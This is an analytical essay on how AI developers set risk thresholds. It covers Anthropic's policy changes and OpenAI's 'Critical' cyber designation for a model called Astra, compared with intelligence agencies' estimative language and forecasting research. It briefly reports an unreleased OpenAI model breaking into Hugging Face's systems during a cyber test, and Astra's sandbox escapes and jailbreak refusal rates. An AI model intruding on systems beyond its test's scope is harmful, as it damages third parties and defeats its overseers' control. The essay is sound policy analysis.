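The limits that Anthropic abandoned in February 2026 were mostly in the bottom left of the table. The central promise was to keep risks "below acceptable levels", and the threshold causing trouble that month was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Neither includes a number. Anthropic had removed several of its numerical rules in 2024, well before Karnofsky described the pressure on staff. If numbers had been the main source of distortion, removing them should have eased that pressure.

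The top right of the table provides a partial test, because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had crossed that line. Crossing it mainly commits the company to pursuing goals on its Roadmap. Anthropic was willing to say it had crossed this numerical threshold, which had light consequences, but had earlier struggled with a qualitative one that had heavier consequences. However, it made the announcement in a filing for a share offering, where hiding a serious risk from investors can be very expensive. In terms of the model above, C was low, but L was also unusually high.

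Defenders of version 3.0 can answer that precision was part of the problem. Thomas says it was extremely hard to specify crisp thresholds sensibly years in advance, and Anthropic reports that its pre-set capability levels turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected. But those levels were descriptions that seemed crisp only until someone had to apply them, so their failure shows that thresholds are hard to set early, whether in words or in numbers.

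Removing the forced response also has a drawback. Chris Painter of METR warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm. A threshold that forces no response can still create such a moment if someone announces that it has been crossed and other people care.

### When it pays to fix a rule in advance

Lawyers have long argued about a similar choice, between rules and standards. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when someone decides what the law requires. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, sets the requirement before people act. A standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, leaves much of the requirement for a court to decide afterwards, when it judges whether a particular driver went too fast.

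The distinction between rules and standards is separate from the one between numbers and words, since a rule such as "No overtaking on the bridge" contains no number. Kaplow also separates the choice between a rule and a standard from how complicated a law is, because a rule can contain many exceptions and a standard can be applied crudely.

On his account, rules cost more to write, because someone has to investigate the question thoroughly beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because every driver has to guess what a court would say and every court has to work out the answer. A rule therefore pays when many similar cases will arise, and a standard pays when cases are rare or very different from one another. If R is the extra cost of writing the rule, s is the saving each time someone applies it, and n is the number of cases before it goes out of date, the rule is worth writing when

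n × s > R

Suppose it takes 600 days of staff time to work out a good threshold in advance, and that having one saves 20 days of argument over each release. The threshold must cover more than 30 releases to save more time than it took to set. A developer that releases six major models a year, and has to rewrite the threshold annually, saves only 120 days. This suggests that a standard applied by judgement at each release would suit such a developer better than a fixed threshold. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in under five months, so a threshold may not last even a year.

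But if 12 companies used the same threshold, it would cover 72 releases and save 1,440 days. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the case for fixed thresholds is stronger for a regulator or an industry body than for a single company. This fits the history of Anthropic, which tried to write detailed rules for dangers nobody had yet encountered and then had to apply them by itself.

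The theory of rules and standards was developed for public law, and two of its assumptions fail here. One is that whoever interprets a standard is independent of the party it governs. A court is independent of the driver when it interprets "excessive speed", but a company that interprets "acceptable risk" is judging its own conduct. This removes much of the appeal of a standard, which depends on someone trustworthy deciding later what it requires.

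Courts can also usually wait for an accident and award damages afterwards, which gives careful drivers a reason to slow down. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so someone has to apply the standard before the release. The details of the standard can still be settled late. A company does not need to know in 2026 exactly what would make a 2029 model too dangerous, as long as somebody decides before the model's test results come in.

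### Astra and OpenAI's qualitative threshold

OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how a standard worked under pressure. In August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had met the Critical threshold.

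One way to meet the threshold is to exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the training data might have included material from the test, so it built another from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

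A threshold defined as a score on ExploitBench would have worked badly for OpenAI. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test measures, and some of its model's perfect score may have reflected memorisation rather than skill. Because OpenAI's threshold was qualitative, the company could switch to better tests without changing it.

But the same wording could have let OpenAI avoid the designation. The expert assessments it describes cover one browser and one operating system, and a company keen to release its model might have argued that this was not "many". OpenAI interpreted the word cautiously, though the text did not require it to.

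The threshold changed OpenAI's practices. Once the company decided that Astra might be Critical, it began monitoring all use of the model that involved tools, such as those for running code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company also describes great expense and delay in its research.

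It is less clear how far the threshold caused the pause in training. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The company cites both the incident and Astra's capabilities as reasons for slowing down. The incident also made the danger much harder to deny, which would have raised L in the simple model and made a cautious reading of the threshold more attractive.

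Karnofsky predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Astra is some evidence against this, since OpenAI accepted delays that its framework required. But the delays lasted weeks, whereas he feared Anthropic's higher thresholds would require years of delay.

OpenAI's wording made it less clear when Astra was safe enough to release. The company judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to jailbreak the model for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell nearly fivefold, and further filters and monitoring back up those refusals.

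This is an improvement, but an outsider cannot tell from "sufficiently minimize" whether 8.5% is low enough, or whether OpenAI would have accepted 15%. A quantified limit would have been more useful for the decision to release Astra than for the decision to call it dangerous.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, two weeks before it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the document dated back to 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it described. Anthropic had also revised its rules as its models approached the thresholds in them, and a sceptic could see a pattern of companies rewriting limits as soon as those limits start to matter.

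The cases differ in that OpenAI applied its existing requirements to Astra while planning new ones. It said the new approach would build on and extend beyond the framework. On Kaplow's account, this is a sensible time to write more detailed rules, because the first real case has shown what they need to cover. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the new text keeping the requirement that slowed Astra down.

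### Anthropic's delay without a trigger

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic was prepared to extend the delay and would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors.

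Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic chose to slow down. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. A fixed threshold might even have discouraged the delay, if staff had taken being below it as permission to carry on. The decision also weakens the claim that acting alone is pointless. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay even though Amodei called that "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

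In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week pause is a borderline case, and it falls far short of what the old policy could have required. Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

The delay was entirely at Anthropic's discretion, so nobody outside the company could have demanded it or can insist that it continue. The delay is also hard to verify. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished the first stage of training on one set of models and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

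The public will see whether training restarts in January, but it will need evidence from Anthropic or outside evaluators to know whether the company has met its higher standard. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of employees, and they may be able to tell.

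## Why did intelligence agencies resist putting numbers on their judgements?

American intelligence analysts have argued since 1951 about whether to state probabilities as numbers, and many of their objections resemble those that AI companies make now. Some thought the evidence was too weak to justify a figure, or worried that readers would trust a figure too much. Others thought numbers made the writing worse. The agencies eventually adopted standard words tied to ranges of percentages, which partly solved the problem.

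### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". The warning was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies. About twenty experts had worked on the draft, and the agencies' representatives had approved the final text.

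Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, had joined the office a few months before the estimate appeared and went on to direct it. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalls that a few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

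Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. This was the 29th estimate the office had produced, and Kent wondered whether the Board had also agreed on the wording of the others without agreeing on the odds.

Vague wording probably made judgements easier to agree on, because nobody had to give up their own view. The 16 companies that promised in Seoul not to run "intolerable" risks may have been able to agree for the same reason.

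### Kent's five grades

Kent and Maxwell Foster, a lawyer on the Board, tried to give fixed meanings to the agencies' estimative language (the words analysts use to express probability). They first reserved "possible" for events whose likelihood nobody could estimate, and Kent's first rule was that analysts must never add an adjective to it. Any horse in a ten-horse race can possibly win, even a lame one, so calling an outcome "possible" doesn't indicate its odds, and adding "serious" only makes it seem to.

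They wanted a scale for everything else. Their first version started with 11 words and phrases and attached odds to them. Kent soon decided that this was backwards. Intelligence was seldom good enough to justify such fine distinctions, and even when it was, readers could not have inferred them from the words. The second version started with the odds and had only five grades.

| Term | Probability | Resulting range |
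|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

Kent did not ask analysts for exact figures, and he allowed synonyms such as "likely" for "probable". But he noticed that even a well-defined word can mislead. If analysts call an important event "improbable" when they mean it has a 30% chance, readers will probably dismiss it, even though a 30% chance of something dangerous deserves attention.

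A few offices pinned the chart to the wall, and some colleagues wanted to print it inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at or attacked it. Foster left early, and Kent gave up on an official vocabulary and nagged his associates instead. He also doubted anyone could have enforced one, because the director of the CIA chaired the final review and nobody would tell him that a phrase he had just written in was not allowed.

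### What readers took the words to mean

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by David Wark published alongside Kent's essay, tested whether analysts and their readers understood expressions of probability in the same way. Wark asked them what chance out of 100, in steps of ten, each of 41 expressions conveyed. Replies came from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of a group answered within ten points of its most common answer.

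| Expression | Analysts: most common answer | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers: most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% | 90 | 94% |
| Probably | 75 | 90% | 70 | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 80% | 20 | 79% |
| We believe | 70 | 55% | 70 | 54% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% | 50 | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 49% | 70 | 55% |

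Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. The results suggest that Kent was right to build his scale on words like "probable" and to distrust "serious possibility", whose meaning was still unsettled 13 years after the Yugoslav estimate. The State Department's planners took the phrase to mean odds well below 65% in 1951, but the policy officers' most common answer in 1964 was 70%.

Wark also asked about words for quantities, and the results were worse. A third of respondents said that no number could express a "significant" portion of something, and those who did give a range most often chose 20 to 50%. Anthropic's current policy uses the same kind of word in the phrase "significantly more likely".

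Only one of the 303 respondents thought that none of the expressions of probability had a numerical equivalent. Wark admits that people who disliked the idea of numerical equivalents probably didn't return the form. Still, analysts who wrote only in words evidently had rough numbers in mind.

### The case for words

Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". He meant "poets" as a mild insult, but he reports their arguments fairly.

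One opponent told Kent that he was behaving like a sociologist, using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". If an analyst has a hunch based on a few ambiguous reports, calling it a 70% chance may make it look like a measurement. Kent's wide ranges address part of this objection, since "give or take about 12" hardly looks like a measurement. But they don't help an analyst who has no idea whether the chance is 20% or 80%. Kent accepted that such cases exist, so he kept the word "possible" for them.

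The poets also valued rhetoric. When the evidence could not support "probably", an analyst might write that the Soviet leader "may well" have had something in mind. The poets thought this phrase gave readers a sense of the odds that "may" alone would not. Kent considered it a fudge that let analysts suggest odds without being answerable for them, and the poets invited him to try writing without any fudging.

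The poets' most telling argument was that many readers were poets too, and would miss a careful distinction between "probable" and "almost certain" however hard the writer had worked on it. Kent admitted this, adding "I am not reconciled; I deplore it". Wark's survey gives Kent some support, because most policy officers did understand "probably" much as analysts meant it. But it tested readers who were thinking about the words, not reading a long report in a hurry.

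Some of the resistance was about professional dignity. R. Jack Smith, one of Kent's chief deputies, complained that phrases like "a 2-to-1 chance" were turning the office into "the biggest bookie shop in town". Kent replied that he would rather be a bookie than a poet (Davis 2002, *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis*). A scholar may well dislike sounding like a bookmaker, but bookmakers have a strong reason to get their odds right, because they lose money when they quote bad ones.

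Kent suspected that his colleagues also wanted to avoid responsibility for their judgements. When an estimate is difficult but not impossible, he wrote, analysts look for an expression that seems definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility" or distances them from the judgement. His examples included "serious possibility" and "it appears that", the second of which leaves out to whom it appears. He thought analysts, himself included, did this partly without noticing.

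Agencies also faced pressure to provide numbers. Officials who needed figures for planning would not accept that something was impossible to estimate, and might threaten to ask someone less qualified. Kent's office once had to produce tables on how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. It called such work "assumptions" rather than estimates, and printed a red warning across the tables in case someone separated them from the text. AI companies could similarly label their least reliable risk estimates instead of withholding them.

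Stating odds clearly makes it easier to find out how good a forecaster is, but it would not have made the office's judgements correct. *Beacon and Warning*, an essay on Kent's career, concludes that he was far too confident that social science would make world affairs predictable, and that his office's record was decidedly mixed.

### The Pentagon tries percentages

The first large trial of numbers in intelligence reports came about because senior officials at the Pentagon and the White House complained in the early 1970s that the reports gave unqualified conclusions and hid the uncertainty behind them. In *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, a study from the think tank RAND, Brown and Shuford (1973) argued for numbers partly because people could score them later, and because they focus attention on events that can be confirmed.

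In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the US military, began putting percentages in some of its reports, along with letters from A to C to show the analyst's confidence in the sources. One general behind the idea reasoned that if weather forecasters could give percentages, intelligence analysts could too. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the agency then surveyed 750 readers. Of the 128 who replied, most liked the percentages but cared little for the letters. That July the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all the major judgements in one of its main series of reports.

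The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years more. Marchio finds no definitive explanation for its end, but thinks the departure of its sponsors mattered most. The deputy secretary of defence who had pressed for it left in January 1977, and the agency's director left seven months later. A 1977 study based on 97 interviews with producers and users of intelligence elsewhere in government found them content with words like "probably", even though they knew people interpreted the words differently.

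One of the agency's analysts told Marchio that the percentages had not always worked well, because some analysts lacked training and the agency did not consistently track whether their judgements proved accurate. The lack of tracking seems to have been a serious flaw, because an analyst who writes "70%" and never learns how often such predictions come true has no way to improve. The agency took on the risk of false precision without getting the main benefit of numbers, which is that people can check them.

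### Reform after 2001

Words remained the norm for the rest of the century, but analysts used them inconsistently. In *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, Kesselman (2008) examined the key judgements of estimates from the 1950s until after 2001 and found that the vocabulary varied widely across the decades.

The failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction revived the argument. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to evaluate whether their reports properly expressed uncertainty. In 2005 a presidential commission on the Iraq failure called for routine ways of "quantifying uncertainty". The first common standards came in 2007 in a directive known as ICD 203, which required analysts to state their level of confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, a US government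 college, the directive did not define the levels, so agencies applied them inconsistently.

In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended attaching numerical probabilities to judgements whenever possible. The agencies only partly followed this advice. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US agencies, and its revised directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to choose from set terms, each with a percentage range. Later amendments dealt with training and with complaints about analysis, and did not change the scale.

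Britain's Defence Intelligence similarly developed a "probability yardstick" in the early 2000s, and the government now uses an updated version across its intelligence assessments. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts, gives the current ranges in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| United States | Range | United Kingdom | Range (approximate) |
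|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Over 0% to 5% |

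The poets' first objection is still part of official British policy. PHIA explains that analysts use words instead of figures like 55% because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and readers might take a figure as too precise. The British ranges also have gaps between them, which Defence Intelligence (2023) says are meant to avoid a false impression of accuracy.

"Realistic possibility" breaks Kent's rule against putting an adjective on "possible", but it is much less harmful than "serious possibility" was because anyone can look up what it means. However, the American and British scales do not match. An American analyst should call a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst should call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more alarming.

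Both countries ask analysts to keep likelihood separate from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true, and confidence is how well supported that judgement is. An analyst might put the chance of a coup at 30% after years of close study or after reading two newspaper articles. The American directive forbids giving a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

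### The Canadian division

Alan Barnes directed the Middle East and Africa analysts in the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, part of the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Following Kent, he introduced a set of terms with numerical equivalents, and his division kept a record of the numbers, according to an article in Policy Options.

Recording the numbers let the division check how accurate its forecasts were. Barnes and the psychologist David Mandel later scored a large set of them using standard measures and published the results openly in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). Few intelligence organisations have allowed anything similar.

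Barnes also described the initiative in a 2016 article and explained why analysts had been reluctant. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) summarises the reasons. Analysts found it hard to calculate a number when the uncertainty came from their own lack of knowledge, and they feared that numbers would look falsely precise. They also worried that managers would use the numbers to judge their performance, because numbers are easy to test.

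The first two reasons are objections to the quality of the estimates. The third is an objection to making judgements that can be scored, and better estimates would not remove it. It is also hard to reconcile with the first two, because if a number is too rough to mean anything, a poor score based on it should not mean much either.

### What changed, and what did not

The reforms fixed the problem Kent discovered in 1951. A Board that used the current American scale could not approve "likely" while one member meant 20% and another 80%. Defined terms also make it possible to check a batch of judgements. The scale defines "likely" as 55 to 80%, so if an agency calls 20 events "likely", between 11 and 16 of them should happen. If only six do, the agency has been overconfident. If the word were undefined, the agency could answer that it had meant something weaker.

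But a range can still cover very different probabilities. "Likely" can mean anything from slightly more probable than not to four to one in favour. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman wants analysts to give single figures instead, and argues from experiments that the finer distinctions reflect real differences in judgement. In *War and Chance*, a review of Friedman's book, a CIA officer writing under a pen name (Heard, 2019) calls this more radical than almost anyone else's position, but thinks analysts should at least stop recoiling from numbers.

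It is also unclear how often analysts use the official scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage of them used it. Many judgements go out in emails and phone calls, where seven grades are cumbersome, so the former analyst proposes four. This is one person's impression, but it matches Kent's experience with his chart.

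Standards can also make writing timid. Gregory Treverton, who once helped run the council that produces the US estimates, thinks the reforms after Iraq made analysts more averse to risk. In *Writing Intelligible Intelligence* (2019), he jokes that analysts come close to assessing "with high confidence" that the sun will rise. In its directive, ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, but an analyst can follow every rule about wording and still choose easy questions.

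Public scoring has made the least progress. Neither the American nor the British standards require agencies to publish how often their judgements prove right. Researchers who want to score verbal reports may have to ask other people to read each forecast and guess the probability behind it, so the score depends partly on their guesses. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) adapts this method from earlier work. In Britain, PHIA's common standards (2025) call for falsifiable judgements that include a verbal probability and a timeframe, which should make them easier to score.

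AI companies have not yet even defined the words they use for likelihood. Anthropic's Risk Report calls severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely", which an American intelligence analyst would read as a 5 to 20% chance. Anthropic may have meant something far lower, but readers can't tell from the phrase alone. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra is similarly unclear. Since 2005, US intelligence estimates have carried a note, which Marchio reprints, reserving that phrase for improbable events with serious consequences. But OpenAI soon concluded that Astra had the capability.

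### Where the comparison breaks down

An intelligence estimate informs someone else's decision, whereas a risk threshold constrains the organisation that sets it. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, advisers gave President Obama different probabilities that bin Laden was there, and Obama concluded that it was "fifty-fifty". Friedman thinks the advisers' figures implied about two in three. Obama could order the raid at either probability. A company with a 60% limit on some risk would have to stop at two in three but could carry on at one in two, so an error of that size would determine whether it had to stop.

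AI companies also have more at stake than analysts when they state a number. An analyst who estimates the probability of a coup risks some embarrassment, but does not have to cancel anything if the estimate is high. An AI company with a high risk estimate may have to delay a release. If analysts resisted numbers when only their reputations were at stake, companies are likely to resist harder.

On the other hand, one of the poets' best arguments, the charge of false precision, is weaker against thresholds. It applies to estimates of the risk, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is chosen rather than measured, so it cannot be falsely precise. Nobody asked Kent what chance of an invasion the United States should tolerate, so the intelligence dispute offers little guidance on how to choose a limit.

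The agencies' scales would also be too coarse for catastrophic risk. In Britain, a "remote chance" covers probabilities from just above zero to about 5%, so it includes both 1 in 20 and 1 in 10,000. The American scale goes no lower than 1%. These scales are reasonable for coups and elections, but most of the argument about AI catastrophes concerns probabilities in the lowest grade or below it. A company that copied them would need several more grades at the bottom, probably each a tenth of the one above.

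Agencies can also learn from their mistakes faster, because they make many judgements about events that will either happen or not within a year or so. This is how Mandel and Barnes could score so many. An AI company could score its own predictions the same way on smaller matters, such as how a model will do in its next evaluation or how soon someone will get past its safeguards.

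## What do experiments show about words and numbers?

Experiments mostly favour numbers over words. Readers agree much more on what a number means than on what a word means, and rounding forecasts to a few broad categories makes them less accurate. But giving estimates as numbers makes overconfident people more overconfident, and the experiments concern events far more common than an AI catastrophe.

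### How differently people read the same word

Ott (2021), in *Words Representing Numeric Probabilities in Medical Writing Are Ambiguous and Misinterpreted*, asked 131 American-trained doctors to put a percentage on 27 words common in medical articles. Their average for "possible" was 35%, with a standard deviation of 23 points, so answers as far apart as 12% and 58% were ordinary. For 23 of the words, fewer than four in ten doctors gave the most common answer. That measure exaggerates the confusion because it counts answers of 70% and 75% as disagreement. The words also appeared without surrounding sentences, which some doctors objected to.

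Patients differ at least as much in how they read these words. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that the average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. In 10 of the 12 samples where people gave a preference, most wanted numbers, alone or with words. Health workers often choose words, however, because they worry that patients will not understand numbers.

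One remedy is to define the words, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes a 2009 test of this approach by Budescu and colleagues. They showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that each term conveyed. One group had no guidance, a second could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and a third saw the range printed beside the word, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]".

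The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that the table of definitions helped only slightly. Readers still took high probabilities to be lower than the IPCC meant, and low ones to be higher. Printing the numerical range in the sentence worked better, and later studies covering 24 countries and 17 languages found the same. An AI company that calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" may therefore alarm readers more than it intends, even if it defines the phrase in an appendix.

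### Printing the range beside the word

Mandel and Irwin then asked whether the word adds anything when the range is also given. Their 1,202 online participants read about 1,000 displaced civilians and an analyst's forecast that half would survive (or, for some participants, die), then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. Before reading the forecast, 902 participants saw NATO's full scale, on which "likely" means 60 to 90% and "unlikely" means 10 to 40%. The results below are for those 902.

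| Forecast given as | Best estimate inside NATO's range | Answered about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

In the word-only group, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, though some participants may have used 50% to mean "don't know". People who looked at the scale again just before answering did better, but still worse than those who had the range in front of them. Adding the word to the range did not improve answers. Three in ten people who had just read a range still gave a best estimate outside it.

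*Verbal probabilities*, another online experiment, found that readers did better with the US intelligence agencies' scale. Their interpretations of individual terms matched the official ranges reasonably well, and almost perfectly for "roughly even chance". They did worse on "likely" and "unlikely". They also gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than it has on the scale, which is the error that matters most for catastrophic risks.

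Several older studies that Mandel and Irwin cite found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. An organisation that states probabilities in words is therefore probably following its own preference more than its readers'.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome o:

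(f − o)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Likely", defined as 55–80% | 0.04 to 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.64 |
| "Likely", with no definition | None | None |

Nobody can score the accuracy of a "likely" forecast until someone assigns the word a number. Even the official American definition covers a range of probabilities, so if the event happens, the highest possible score is about five times the lowest.

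The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and says so, expects a score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

The same forecaster would expect a score of 0.25 whether they claimed 90% to look decisive or 50% to look cautious. A good forecaster can score badly on a single forecast through bad luck, so researchers average the scores of many forecasts.

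### Is the extra precision false?

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether rounding forecasts makes them less accurate. It should not if, as critics of numerical forecasts say, the difference between a 60% and a 70% chance of a coup is arbitrary. The study used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

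The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a broader category and calculated how much this worsened the Brier scores. With three categories, every forecast between 67% and 100% became 83.3%. The average increases in error were as follows.

| Forecasters | Official US scale (7 terms) | 7 equal categories | 3 categories | 2 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
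| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding made every group's forecasts less accurate, which is strong evidence against the critics. The best forecasters lost the most because their scores started closest to zero, which is a perfect score. If a superforecaster gives 98% to an event that happens, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 83.3% raises the score to 0.028, about 70 times higher. A few such cases inflate the average losses, but the superforecasters' median loss with two categories was still 142%.

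However, the official US scale reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%. Well-defined words can therefore keep nearly all the information in an ordinary forecast. Schemes with two or three levels cause the large losses, and they are closer to what AI companies publish when they call a risk "low" or "acceptable".

Forecasters' ability to make fine distinctions between probabilities did not depend on their education or mathematical skill. Those who had an hour's training in probability, worked in teams or answered more questions could make finer distinctions, so the analysts whom Sherman Kent called "poets" could probably learn to make them too.

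The evidence for precision is weaker at very low probabilities. When researchers rounded forecasts of 0 to 14% to a single value, superforecasters' error rose by an average of 86%, but the median result among all forecasters improved slightly. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman noted that precision brought especially large gains in accuracy for very rare events, which fits the superforecasters' results but not the median for all forecasters. Most people's distinctions between low probabilities seem to contain more noise than information, so a company that claims a risk is 1% rather than 5% should be able to point to a good forecasting record.

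The study has two other limits. The forecasters looked an average of 76 days ahead, and they all gave numbers, so rounding those numbers only imitates what people would do if they had to choose words.

### Do numbers change what people decide?

A falsely precise number might also make decision-makers reckless. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, mostly American military officers, and 3,017 online participants. In the first of two experiments, people read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces. Some saw the probabilities as words and others as numbers, and everyone rated their support from one to seven.

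Numbers made people more cautious or had no clear effect. Among 199 officials who read about the hostage rescue, average support for it was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting to gather more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. A second group of 208 officials, who read all three proposals, showed no clear overall difference in support between words and numbers.

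Numbers may not have made the officials more careful in general. The difference was largest in the middling version of the proposals, where analysts thought it "likely", or 65% likely, that the hostages were at the suspected site. If readers take "likely" to mean more than 65%, the number gave them lower odds that the hostages were there. Either way, the experiment does not support the fear that numbers give readers false confidence. It also suggests a commercial reason for a company to prefer words. If boards and regulators react as the officials did, a proposal to release a model will meet less resistance when it describes the risks in words.

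The second experiment produced the best evidence against numbers. Participants estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or seven standard terms. Using percentages made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. People who feel nearly sure may start from 100% and come down only to 95%. On the official scale, "very likely" starts at 80%, so a limited set of words can stop people from claiming too much certainty.

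### How accurate are the experts?

Overconfidence is common even among professionals. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials of more than forty NATO allies and partners. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The statements they rated as more probable were true more often, so they knew something about the subjects, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

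Using words did not eliminate overconfidence. In a random subset of answers that used standard terms, statements that officials called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. A short warning helped more. Officials who spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower scores are better). They would still have scored better by answering 50% every time.

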